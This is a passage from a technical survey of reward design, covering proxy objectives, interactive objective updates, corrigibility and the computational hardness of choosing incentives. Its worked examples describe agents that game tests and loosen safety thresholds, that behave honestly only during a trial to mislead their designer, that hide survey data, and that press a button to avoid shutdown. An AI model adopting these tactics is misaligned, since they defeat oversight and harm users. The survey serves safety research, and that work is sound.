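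The same table describes a designer who mentions all four attributes but gets their weights wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies of this kind. Its result uses the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. Suppose the attributes can't grow or shrink without limit. If true utility is at or below a given level in some state on the frontier, then there is a proxy that rises with every attribute and that, when optimized, is guaranteed to bring true utility to that level or below. If no state on the frontier is that bad, there is no such proxy.

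The recommender's frontier includes a state with 10 units of ad revenue and nothing else, which has a true utility of 10. A proxy that includes all four attributes can therefore do more damage than one that leaves out two. Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant agent rewarded for meals served and customer satisfaction. If it weighs the two badly enough, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. A proxy that includes every attribute can lead to the worst state only if the set of feasible states has an unusual shape.

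They also prove that a proxy can be almost exactly right about nearly every state and still be catastrophic, because it may assign its highest value to a tiny region around the worst state. In their railway example, an agent controls two switches and values three of the four settings correctly but ranks the setting that causes a crash highest.

All these results show that harmful proxies exist, but not how likely a designer is to end up with one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and call the proxy with the tiny region "not particularly natural". In the recommender, moderate errors in the weights do only moderate harm.

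However, small errors can do serious harm in less contrived cases. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent whose proxy is correct except that it gives a small reward for an intermediate step towards the real goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1,000 points but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for 10,000 steps. The agent averages about 0.1 points per step by pursuing the goal. If the proxy also pays 50 points for each step spent at the intermediate stage, the agent earns far more by staying there forever. The coding agent did something similar when its bonus for diagnosis was too high.

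### How much a safe objective has to specify

Marklund and colleagues do not assume that utility can fall without limit, but they still reach a pessimistic conclusion. In their model, the true reward always lies between −1 and 1, and an outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between two baselines. The first is the value of a policy chosen without any information about the world or the designer's wishes. A robot with such a policy would probably fall over and lie there harmlessly. The second, which they expect to be much lower, is the value that results when a highly capable agent maximizes an arbitrary objective.

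One example is a coding agent that manages software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also changes the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests. The grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout, although both measures have improved.

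Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the designer's preferences a safe proxy must contain:

*information ≥ D/p*

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D measures how far the safety threshold is above a baseline, the value of maximizing an arbitrary objective. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins, one with its chance of heads set by the threshold and the other by the baseline plus half its standard deviation. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Dividing by p matters because the agent may be unable to achieve the first safe outcome on its list, so the proxy has to cover many alternatives.

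Suppose the two chances of heads are 0.5 and 0.01, and p is one in a million. D is then about 2.3 bits, and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits (about 0.3 megabytes), which is a small amount for a modern developer. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive amount because they think safe outcomes are far rarer than one in a million. They estimate that describing a single outcome for their coding agent might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

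The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about any other blackout. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the result to groups of similar outcomes that share a reward. They argue that grouping wouldn't help much, but this assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, which keeps p as small as before. If a capable agent could almost always achieve some version of "the lights stay on", p for that group would be close to 1, and the minimum in the numerical example would fall to about 2.3 bits.

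Even a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent optimizes it only weakly. Marklund and colleagues call this *Goldilocks' Law*. They consider an agent that balances the proxy against a penalty for departing from the best policies available without any information. They prove that if some of these policies can turn out better than others, some combination of proxy and optimization level improves on the uninformed baseline.

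The proof doesn't show how much optimization is right. In the recommender, the best place to stop is at a proxy reward of 10, but the designer can't identify that point from the proxy alone. The designer would also have to look at diversity and well-being, and could then revise the objective while the agent is still working.

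## Updating the objective while the agent works

A designer who watches diversity and well-being during the optimization can change the recommender's objective before either collapses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model of incomplete proxies to cover this case. At fixed intervals, the designer sees the state of the world, including the attributes the proxy leaves out, and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the agent off. Each proxy can still include only J of the L attributes, but the designer can choose different ones at each review.

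In this approach, the designer changes the proxy while true utility is still rising, and chooses the new one by comparing what a little more of each attribute is worth at that moment. The designer doesn't need to wait for an exploit, as in patching, or predict what the agent would do under every possible reward.

### What regular reviews guarantee

Reviews alone do not guarantee that the agent will increase true utility. Suppose the recommender starts, as before, with revenue and engagement at 2 and with diversity and well-being at 6.78, for a true utility of 17.6. An agent that has to improve its proxy, but is otherwise free to do anything, could raise revenue by 0.001 and let diversity and well-being drop to 0, reducing true utility to about 4. It could do this before the first review, however soon that came. By Proposition 3, the most a designer can guarantee against a worst-case agent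 is a gain of zero, by switching it off immediately.

This agent destroys diversity and gets almost nothing in return. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule out such behavior by assuming the agent is *efficient*, meaning it never changes attributes more than its gain in proxy reward requires. An efficient recommender may still reduce diversity, but only to free up attention and screen space for revenue or engagement.

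Whether such a trade helps the designer depends on the *sensitivity* of each attribute, which is the gain in true utility from raising it, per unit of the shared resource this uses up:

*sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)*

In the recommender, true utility is the sum of the attributes, so the numerator is 1. Resource use is the sum of their squares, so the denominator is 2s for an attribute at level s, and the sensitivity is 1/(2s). The sensitivity is 0.25 for revenue, which is at level 2, and about 0.07 for diversity, which is at 6.78. Moving a small amount of resource from diversity to revenue therefore gains more than three times as much true utility as it loses.

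By Theorem 3, the designer should include in the proxy the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, provided there is no tie over which ones these are. The proxy should value them as true utility does when all other attributes are fixed at their current levels. Any efficient move that increases this proxy then also increases true utility, as long as the agent stays close enough to the current state. The agent can take resources only from attributes that matter less at the margin and spend them on attributes that matter more. Sensitivities change as the state moves, but for small moves they change too little to cancel the gain.

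The designer of the recommender would start with a proxy that mentions revenue and engagement, the two neglected attributes. This same proxy led to a true utility of 14.1 when nobody updated it. The next table, calculated from the formulas, shows what the designer would see if the agent took everything from diversity and left well-being alone.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity | Well-being | Sensitivity of revenue and engagement | Sensitivity of diversity | True utility |
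|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.78 | 6.78 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 17.56 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.78 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 18.78 |
| 4 | 4.69 | 6.78 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 19.47 |
| 4.24 | 4.24 | 6.78 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 19.51 |
| 5 | 2 | 6.78 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 18.78 |

The guarantee ends when revenue, engagement and diversity all reach 4.24. The three attributes then have equal sensitivities, but the designer can mention only two in the objective. Taking more from well-being would still help, but the agent might take from diversity instead. In general, the guarantee lasts until the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal. If the agent had taken equally from diversity and well-being, the gains would have continued until all four attributes reached 5, which gives the maximum true utility of 20.

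In the last row, the designer reviews too late. The proxy reward is 10, which was the ideal stopping point when the agent took equally from both unmentioned attributes, but on this route true utility is already falling. The designer can still correct the mistake by mentioning only diversity, which now has the highest sensitivity. If the agent takes the resources it needs from well-being, all four attributes end at 5.

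### How often to review

Under Proposition 4, the maximum distance the agent can move between reviews (its top speed multiplied by the time between them) must be small enough to keep it inside the neighbourhood where Theorem 3 holds. If it is, true utility rises throughout the interval whenever the proxy does, and the designer can run such intervals one after another.

The neighbourhood shrinks as the sensitivities converge. Suppose the agent takes equally from diversity and well-being. If revenue and engagement are both at 2, it can raise each to 6.78 before true utility falls below its value at the last review. From 4 it can raise them only to 5.83, and from 4.9 only to about 5.1. An agent that raises each by 3 between reviews would land exactly on the optimum from 2, but from 4 it would overshoot to 7, and true utility would fall from 19.7 to 16. The designer therefore has to slow the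 agent down or review more often as it approaches the optimum, although a small overshoot there reduces true utility only slightly.

All this assumes that the world changes gradually. The coding agent takes discrete actions, so its designer has no nearby states in which to compare sensitivities, and Theorem 3 does not help.

### Holding the other attributes constant

The designer would need fewer reviews if the agent could leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. If the proxy equals true utility when those attributes stay fixed, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility (Proposition 2). But there may be no gain to make. If the recommender's agent cannot change diversity or well-being, revenue and engagement have to share the 8 units of resource they already use. The best division is an even split, which they already have at their starting values of 2 each, so the agent can't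 improve on it.

Proposition 5 combines this restriction with regular reviews. At each review, the designer mentions the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one. In the recommender, the designer could begin with revenue and diversity, which together use 50 units of resource. The agent moves both to 5, and their total rises from 8.78 to 10. At the next review, the designer mentions engagement and well-being, the agent moves both of those to 5 as well, and true utility reaches 20.

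The designer pairs a high-sensitivity attribute with a low-sensitivity one here because the agent can take resources only from attributes that the proxy includes. Under Theorem 3, the agent instead takes resources from attributes that the proxy leaves out, so the designer includes only the most sensitive attributes in the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process reaches the optimum. True utility never falls and can't rise above its maximum, so it must converge. It can't converge at a state where two sensitivities differ, because putting those two attributes in the objective would raise utility further. The proof assumes that true utility is concave and resource use convex, which broadly means that each extra amount of an attribute adds no more utility than the last and uses at least as many resources. Under these assumptions, a state with equal sensitivities and no spare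 resources is the best feasible state.

An agent like this would be difficult to build because, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, it would have to avoid affecting a presumably large and unknown set of attributes. The recommender's agent, for example, would have to know how each change in its rankings affects community well-being.

### What the designer has to know

The designer has a similar difficulty, because choosing a proxy by Theorem 3 requires ranking the sensitivities of *all* the attributes, including those that no proxy can express. The designer can still learn something about those attributes. For example, a monthly survey might show roughly how well-being is doing, even though it arrives too late and too rarely to reward the agent for each recommendation. But the designer needs some such source of information about every attribute that matters.

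The designer needs only the ranking of the sensitivities, so rough estimates are useful. At the start, the sensitivity of revenue is 3.4 times that of diversity, so a designer who overestimated diversity's sensitivity threefold would still choose the right proxy. If the designer gets the order wrong and mentions diversity and well-being first, those two could rise to 7 each while revenue and engagement fall to 1 each, which lowers true utility from 17.6 to 16. Mistakes about the order become more likely as the sensitivities converge, but they also do less harm.

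An attribute that the designer has never thought of is more dangerous. Suppose the designer doesn't know that well-being matters, and the agent happens to take all its resources from well-being. Revenue and engagement rise to 5.2 each but stay below diversity, which remains at 6.78, so the designer sees no reason to change the proxy at any review. Well-being falls to 0, and true utility ends at 17.2, slightly below where it started.

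### When damage is hard to undo

In the model, any attribute can recover. After the late review in the table, diversity could return from 2 to 5 as soon as the designer mentioned it. On a real platform, the people who made the unusual videos might have left for good. If diversity stayed at 2, the designer could at best divide the remaining resources equally among the other three attributes, for a true utility of 19 instead of 20.

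*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, the study of repeatedly refitted preference models mentioned earlier, also provides some evidence on how well a language model recovers. The experiment ran for four rounds and replaced the human judges with a much larger model, so the researchers could also measure the answers' "true" quality.

The results depended heavily on where each round of training started. When every round continued from the previous round's language model, the model exploited the preference model's errors again in the second round and never recovered, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. When the researchers kept the same method of combining feedback but restarted from the original language model each time, the results improved with every round. Starting from a blend of older and newer models helped on average, but it didn't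 fix the runs that had gone furthest wrong. The researchers attribute the failure to recover to long training, which had narrowed the range of answers the model gave.

The most reliable procedure was to restart the language model each round and train the preference model on all the feedback collected so far. As with bans on exploits, keeping the old corrections helped. Still, some exploitation remained after four rounds under every procedure. The experiments used small models and a simulated judge, and blending worked better with a larger preference model, so stronger systems may recover more easily.

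The interactive model also doesn't allow restarting. A developer can restore an earlier copy of a language model, but the designer of a recommender can't return its users to an earlier state. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for repeated correction during training than for correction of an agent that is already changing the world.

### Agents that foresee the next update

The discussion so far assumes that the agent maximizes its current proxy as if that proxy would never change. An agent that plans further ahead can gain by influencing how the proxy is updated. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies a leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs and has to learn them from its responses over many rounds. A far-sighted follower may accept a worse result now to mislead the leader and do better later.

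Suppose the coding agent's designer tries one round with no penalty. If the agent tampers with the tests, the designer sets λ to 3 from then on. If it works honestly, the designer concludes that no penalty is needed and never checks again. An agent that considers only the trial round uses exploit A, and afterwards earns 4 points per round for honest work under the penalty. A far-sighted agent gives up 5 points by working honestly during the trial, and then earns 12 points instead of 4 in every later round.

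If the agent values a point in the next round at γ points now, the future gain is worth 8γ/(1 − γ), which is more than 5 whenever γ is above about 0.38. At γ = 0.9, the agent gives up 5 points to gain the equivalent of 72.

Haghtalab and colleagues recommend that the leader react more slowly. If the designer's decision takes effect 27 rounds after the trial, and nothing the agent did in the trial affects its reward until then, the gain shrinks to about 4.7 points. Honest work in the trial no longer pays, so the agent reveals what it would do without a penalty. For payoffs between 0 and 1, they prove that the follower gives up at most ε in any round if the leader waits this many rounds before using what it has learned:

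*D = T log(T/ε), rounded up, where T = 1/(1 − γ)*

With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, D is 70. The designer still has to learn from responses that are slightly wrong. These errors can matter a great deal near a penalty at which the agent switches actions, because a response that barely lowers the agent's payoff may lower the designer's by 14 points.

This advice conflicts with Proposition 4, which calls for quick reactions. If the recommender raised revenue and engagement by 0.1 each between reviews, diversity and well-being would fall to 0 after only 51 reviews, so a designer who waited 70 would act too late. The two results concern different situations, since each round in Haghtalab and colleagues' model starts afresh, while the recommender's changes accumulate. But a designer who faces a far-sighted agent in a changing world has both problems, and would probably need to slow the agent down as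 well.

An agent can also affect an update by controlling what the designer finds out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a robot that predicts its reward will be rewritten may withhold information to keep its current reward. For instance, a far-sighted recommender might stop showing people the survey that would reveal falling well-being.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. They call the learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change which reward function it should expect to learn. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change.

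In one experiment, an agent on a small grid can ask its mother or father whether it should become a banker or a doctor. A banker gets a reward of 10 for collecting a pile of money, a doctor gets 1 for collecting a stethoscope, and each step subtracts 0.1. Until the agent asks, its reward is an equal mix of the banker's and the doctor's.

When the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", it avoids asking them and goes straight to the money. It scores 4.9 by its own calculation, but only −0.1 by the reward its parents would have given it. Fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. When it knows that its mother would say "banker", it detours to ask her and scores 9.5, although going straight to the money would have earned 9.9. The detour is worse under both reward functions, but the agent makes it because only her answer sets its reward function to the one it prefers.

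Armstrong and colleagues suggest basing the reward on what would have happened under some fixed default behaviour. For example, the designer could tell an agent to maximize whatever objective people would have written down an hour from now if they had never switched the agent on. Nothing the agent does now can influence that objective. But they think a process that people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable, so avoiding this requires settling a great deal in advance, and designers use interactive updating because they can't do that.

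### Agents that accept updates

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that their method works only if the robot doesn't hinder changes to its proxy. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), examines when a robot has reason to leave a human in control. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot tries to maximize the human's utility, but it isn't sure what that is.

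Suppose a coding agent has a plan with an 80 percent chance of being worth 6 to the designer and a 20 percent chance of being worth −8. Acting immediately is worth 3.2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the agent waits and the designer judges the plan correctly, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 4.8 on average. Theorem 1 in the paper shows more generally that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than acting immediately or switching off, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks the action might be either good or bad.

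Human error weakens this incentive. If the designer makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time, waiting is worth 3.2, the same as acting immediately, and if errors are more frequent, the agent should act on its own. An agent that is certain its plan is worth 6 loses by waiting if there is any chance that the designer will wrongly stop it. Acting without waiting can be sensible, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer its off switch to a toddler travelling alone. But it is dangerous if the agent is certain and mistaken. They worked out the effect of errors for one type of belief and one type of human error, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and errors.

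The recommender's agent doesn't meet the conditions of this game, because it maximizes the current proxy and has no uncertainty about what it should maximize. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, raises the more general objection that the off-switch result requires an agent that already tries to maximize a human's utility, and that building one is an unsolved problem. Hudson instead proposes a way to modify almost any goal so that the agent has no incentive to avoid updates.

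Hudson begins with a case where ordinary penalties fail. An agent has to cross a tile that sometimes triggers a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere disables these requests. With no penalty, the agent walks to its target and refuses to shut down. With a penalty for refusing, it first detours to press the button. If the designer rewards it for accepting, it goes out of its way to trigger requests. In this small world the designer could also penalize pressing the button, but a richer world would contain other ways to prevent requests, including some the designer hadn't thought of.

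Hudson's solution has three parts:

- The agent can refuse any update at no cost, so it has no reason to pay for another way of preventing one.
- The designer rewards each action by how well it would be expected to serve the original goal *if the agent refused updates*, whether or not it actually does. Accepting updates earns a small bonus.
- The agent maximizes only this immediate reward. The long-term consequences enter through the prediction.

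The values in this table are invented, with a bonus of 0.1 for accepting updates.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, refuse updates | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept updates | 8 | 8.1 |
| Go directly, accept updates | 4.5 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, going directly and accepting updates is the worst option, because the agent may have to shut down before it arrives. After the change it is the best option, because pressing the button still loses the agent a point and no longer gains it anything.

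Hudson proves that the modified agent performs as well by its original goal as the unmodified one until the first update request. The proof assumes that the goal gives no reward for its own survival and that the environment doesn't respond differently to agents with different goals. In grid experiments, agents trained with this method usually walked to the target and accepted shutdown, while agents trained in four other ways almost never did. In a second experiment, which tested whether agents would accept a new goal, large rewards for being updated worked nearly as well as this method, but agents trained with those rewards often ignored fruit beside them to look for fruit that would trigger an update.

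The method doesn't discourage an action that prevents updates without lowering the agent's reward, so the designer has to ensure that interfering with the update channel always lowers that reward. Hudson also warns that an agent can do serious damage before anyone requests an update, or unintentionally block requests while doing something else.

Frequent updates can also lead the modified agent to start long projects that the next update makes worthless, because its reward is calculated as if it will keep its current goal. A modified recommender might spend months building an audience for one type of video, which lowers its proxy in the short run, and the designer might change the proxy before the larger audience can raise it. Theorem 3 covers only moves that increase the current proxy, so its guarantee does not apply to those months.

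## How hard it is to compute the best penalty

A designer who knows the true utility and can predict how the agent will respond to any reward may still be unable to find the best reward, because there are too many to compare. Computer scientists measure this difficulty by how computing time grows with the size of the problem. A method runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as the square or the cube. An *NP-hard* problem is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem. A *PSPACE-hard* problem is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers expect such problems to be harder than NP-hard problems need to be. An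 *approximation algorithm* finds an answer that may not be optimal but is guaranteed to be within a known bound of the optimum.

### One linear program per action

The best penalty is easy to compute if the agent has only a few actions and its score for each one changes linearly with whatever the designer controls. For each action, the designer finds the best penalty among those that make that action a best response, then keeps the best of these penalties.

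Each of these smaller problems is a *linear program*, which maximizes a linear formula subject to linear inequalities, and computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time. In the coding example, honest work is a best response if 7 − λ is at least 12 − 5λ, at least 9 − 2λ and at least 0. These three inequalities leave the range from 2 to 7. With the enforcement cost of 0.1λ used earlier, the four programs give:

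| Target action | Penalties that induce it | Best of these | True utility after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit A | 0 to 1 | 0 | −5 |
| Exploit B | 1 to 2 | 1 | −8.1 |
| Honest work | 2 to 7 | 2 | 5.8 |
| Nothing | 7 or more | 7 | −0.7 |

The best result comes from λ = 2, the optimistic designer's choice from earlier.

The computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that this method also works when the leader can commit to acting at random. Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, give a small example. The leader chooses up or down and the follower chooses left or right, with these payoffs (the leader's first):

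| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose the leader commits to playing up with probability p. The follower is willing to go left if p is at least ½. The leader then earns p, which is highest at p = 1, for a payoff of 1. The follower is willing to go right if p is at most ½. The leader then earns 2 + p, which is highest at p = ½, for a payoff of 2.5. Since 2.5 is more than 1, the leader commits to playing up with probability ½.

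Conitzer and Korzhyk, in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, show how to merge the separate programs into one. Commitment makes the computation easier, because finding the leader's best equilibrium in the simultaneous game is NP-hard even to approximate. But finding the best commitment also becomes NP-hard if there is a third player, or if the leader doesn't know which of several types of follower it faces. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, let the leader also promise payments that depend on the outcome, and find that some versions of this problem can be solved in polynomial time while others are NP-hard.

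In a Markov decision process, the designer would need one program for each policy. An agent with two actions in each of 20 states has more than a million deterministic policies, and with 100 states it has about 10³⁰.

### Bonuses on a budget

A problem with many possible policies can still be easy to solve, because a method might not need to check every policy. The agent, for example, can find its best policy in polynomial time without checking them all. But Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the designer's problem is hard in their game of budgeted bonuses. They show that any method for solving the game would also solve the *knapsack problem*, a standard NP-hard problem of choosing items, each with a value and a weight, to get the highest total value within a weight limit.

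They turn any knapsack problem into a bonus problem as follows:

- Each of the n items becomes a branch, and chance sends the agent to one of the branches with equal probability.
- At branch i, the agent can go right, which gives both sides 0, or left, which costs the agent cᵢ (the item's weight) and gives the designer vᵢ (its value).
- The designer's budget equals the weight limit.

The agent goes left at branch i only if the bonus there is at least cᵢ, and any amount above cᵢ is wasted. The designer therefore has to choose a set of branches whose cᵢ add up to no more than the budget, and earns the sum of their values divided by n. These sets correspond exactly to the ways of packing the knapsack, so finding the best bonuses also finds the best packing.

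Suppose the budget is 10 and there are three branches, with costs of 6, 5 and 5 and values of 10, 7 and 7.

| Branches with a full bonus | Total cost | Designer's average value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Second or third | 5 | 7/3, or 2.33 |
| First | 6 | 10/3, or 3.33 |
| Second and third | 10 | 14/3, or 4.67 |
| First and one other | 11 | Over budget |
| All three | 16 | Over budget |

The first branch offers the most value per unit of cost, 1.67 compared with 1.4 for the others. A designer who starts there has 4 left over, which isn't enough for either of the other branches, and ends up with 10/3. It is optimal to skip the first branch and choose the other two.

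With three branches, the designer can check all eight combinations. With 50, there are about 10¹⁵.

### Choosing the reward and the response together

The designer's problem is hard because the bonuses and the policy have to be chosen at the same time. Each half is easy on its own. The agent's best response to fixed bonuses takes polynomial time to compute. For a fixed policy, the designer can use the step-by-step rule described earlier to calculate the smallest bonuses that make the agent follow it, at least in the classes of problem that Ben-Porat and colleagues study. In the example, bonuses of 6, 5 and 5 make the agent go left everywhere.

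The jumps in the designer's value described earlier make this worse. The agent ignores a bonus of 4 where it needs 5, so the designer has to make a yes-or-no decision about each branch. If the agent instead responded in proportion, so that four fifths of the required bonus made it go left four fifths of the time, the designer could put 6 at the first branch and the remaining 4 at the second, for an average value of 5.2. It would then always be optimal to allocate bonuses first where they add the most value per unit, and the problem would be easy.

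Two-level problems can require yes-or-no decisions even if every formula in them is linear. Suppose a leader picks a number x between 0 and 1, and a follower then picks the largest y that exceeds neither x nor 1 − x. If x is 0.8, for example, y is 0.2. Since y is 0 only when x is 0 or 1, a leader who loses enough for each unit of y will choose 0 or 1.

To solve the three-branch example this way, the leader picks three such numbers, with 6x₁ + 5x₂ + 5x₃ at most 10, and maximizes

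*10x₁ + 7x₂ + 7x₃ − 60(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)*

The best choice is 0, 1 and 1, for a total of 14, which again means paying for the second and third branches. The construction works for any knapsack problem with whole-number weights and limit, as long as the loss per unit of y is at least every item's value times its weight. Linear two-level problems are therefore NP-hard in general, although single-level linear programs are easy.

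### Forbidding actions

A designer may accept any policy that avoids certain actions. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) studies how to get such a policy while changing an existing reward function as little as possible. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each reward. The agent may pick any deterministic policy that scores within a small margin of the best, so all such policies have to be acceptable.

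The problem is easy if the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next, because the designer can then treat each state separately. The coding agent makes a single choice, so it fits this case. Suppose the designer could adjust the reward for each action directly, and wanted the reward for honest work to be at least 1 point higher than the reward for either exploit.

| Method | Exploit A | Exploit B | Honest work | Size of change |
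|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties only | 12 to 6 | 9 to 6 | 7 | 6.7 |
| Bonus only | 12 | 9 | 7 to 13 | 6 |
| Smallest change | 12 to 9 | 9 | 7 to 10 | 4.2 |

The last row follows from a formula that Banihashem and colleagues derive. The formula raises the reward of the best permitted action and cuts only rewards above a threshold.

If actions do affect later states, finding the smallest change is NP-hard, and so is approximating it. Let N be the number of states times the number of actions. Banihashem and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a change within a factor of √(N^(1−p)) of the smallest, for any p between 0 and 1. When p is close to 0, this factor is close to √N, or about 32 for 100 states and 10 actions. The result is asymptotic, so it doesn't set an exact limit for a problem of that size, but it rules out any fixed guarantee, such as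 a change at most twice as large as necessary.

The problem is hard because the number of acceptable policies can be exponential in the number of states. A designer who would accept any safe policy can therefore face a harder computation than an attacker who tampers with an agent's reward to force one specific harmful policy. Earlier researchers had solved the attacker's problem, called *reward poisoning*, efficiently in a restricted setting, and Banihashem and colleagues give an efficient approximation for a more general one.

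### Unknown types and far-sighted agents

The designer's task also gets harder if the designer has to learn about the agent along the way. In *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*, Savas, Gupta and Topcu (2020) consider an online retailer who offers a series of discounts to get a customer to buy certain products. The retailer knows the possible customer types but not which one it is dealing with. It wants to make the customer as likely as possible to buy those products, while keeping the expected cost for the most expensive type as low as possible. The customer considers only the immediate reward, and the retailer has no budget limit.

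| Discounts the retailer can offer | What it knows about the customer | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| May depend on everything that has happened | A list of types | PSPACE-hard |
| Fixed for each state and action | A list of types | NP-complete |
| Fixed, for one action per state | A list of types | NP-complete |
| May depend on everything that has happened | The exact type | Polynomial time |

*NP-complete* problems are NP-hard problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Adapting to the customer can save money, because an early purchase may reveal the customer's type. But the retailer needs a plan for every possible history, and ten offers that the customer can accept or decline produce 1,024 histories.

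Savas and colleagues also identify an easy case with unknown types. Suppose the retailer wants to sell ten products, and one type of customer needs a discount of 1 on each while the other needs 5. Selling all ten to the second type costs 50 in discounts even if the retailer learns the customer's type, so the retailer can plan as if every customer were of that type. More generally, the problem takes polynomial time if one type demands at least as much as any other for every action.

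An agent that plans ahead can make the computation much harder. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies a designer who influences an agent with information instead of rewards, such as a navigation app that uses its knowledge of traffic to advise a driver. The app can compute its best strategy in polynomial time if the driver considers only the next step. But if the driver also anticipates future advice, no polynomial-time method can guarantee much more than 1/n of the best possible value, where n is the number of states in which the app has private information, unless NP-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time. The researchers say that their hardness results also apply to designers who modify rewards.

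They also offer a workaround in which the app threatens to stop advising any driver who ignores its advice. The app can compute this strategy quickly, and with it the app earns as much as it could from a driver who plans ahead but doesn't count on future advice. The strategy may still not be optimal.

### Leaders who act in the environment

Sometimes the designer also acts while the agent works, for example by deciding which files to inspect at each step. This is a *stochastic game*, in which both players choose actions in every state. Letchford and colleagues prove that finding the best strategy for the designer to commit to is NP-hard if the designer's actions can depend only on the current state, or on a fixed number of recent steps.

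The proof uses logical formulas made up of clauses, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". The leader commits to calling each variable true or false. The game then starts at a random clause, and the leader can earn a full point only if its commitments make that clause true. It can therefore average a full point only if its commitments satisfy every clause, and deciding whether this is possible is NP-hard.

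A leader with enough memory could get around this by calling a variable true after one clause and false after another. For a leader with unlimited memory who cannot send signals to the follower, Letchford and colleagues instead prove hardness by reduction from the knapsack problem. If the leader can also send signals, they give a method for solving the problem approximately but leave open how hard it is to solve exactly.

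*Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies a broader model with a fixed number of steps, in which each side may have private information. The general problem is PSPACE-hard. But if each step ends with both sides learning everything that happened in it, the leader can find a strategy within ε of the best in time polynomial in 1/ε. If only the leader learns this, the problem remains PSPACE-hard.

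### Hard problems with good solutions

These worst-case theorems imply that no known method is fast on every large instance, but an instance from practice may be much easier than the ones in the proofs. Most of the theorems also concern exact optima, which a designer may not need. Any λ between 2 and 7 gets the coding agent to work honestly, so a designer who doesn't mind losing half a point to enforcement can choose any value in that range without finding the one that loses least.

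Good incentives can be easy to find even when the best ones are hard to compute. Savas and colleagues describe a quick way to find discounts that are certain to work. The retailer computes a route that reaches the target with the highest possible probability, then offers enough at every step to persuade the most demanding type. This may cost more than necessary, and the hard problem is finding the cheapest discounts.

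Even the knapsack problem has a simple approximation. Suppose the designer buys branches in order of value per unit of cost, highest first, until one doesn't fit the budget. The branches already bought and the one that didn't fit are together worth at least as much as the optimum, so the designer can get at least half the optimum by choosing whichever of the two is worth more. This assumes that each branch fits the budget on its own. In the example, the branches already bought are worth 10 and the one that didn't fit is worth 7, compared with an optimum of 14.

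The results on forbidden actions and far-sighted agents are stronger because they also rule out good approximations, though still only in the worst case.

### Trees

Ben-Porat and colleagues find two classes of bonus problem that can be approximated efficiently, although solving either class exactly is still NP-hard. The first consists of *stochastic trees*, in which each state has only one predecessor but actions can have random outcomes. The three-branch example is a stochastic tree. Without randomness, the problem would be easy, because the designer could check every endpoint and pick the best one that the agent can be induced to reach within the budget.

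Their algorithm for these trees, STAR, divides the budget into small units of size ε and works backwards from the ends of the tree. For each state and each number of units, it calculates the highest value that the designer can get from there onwards:

- For each action, it finds the bonus needed to make the agent choose it, and rounds this up to a whole number of units.
- It finds the best way to divide the remaining units among the states that could come next.
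- It records the action with the highest total value for the designer.

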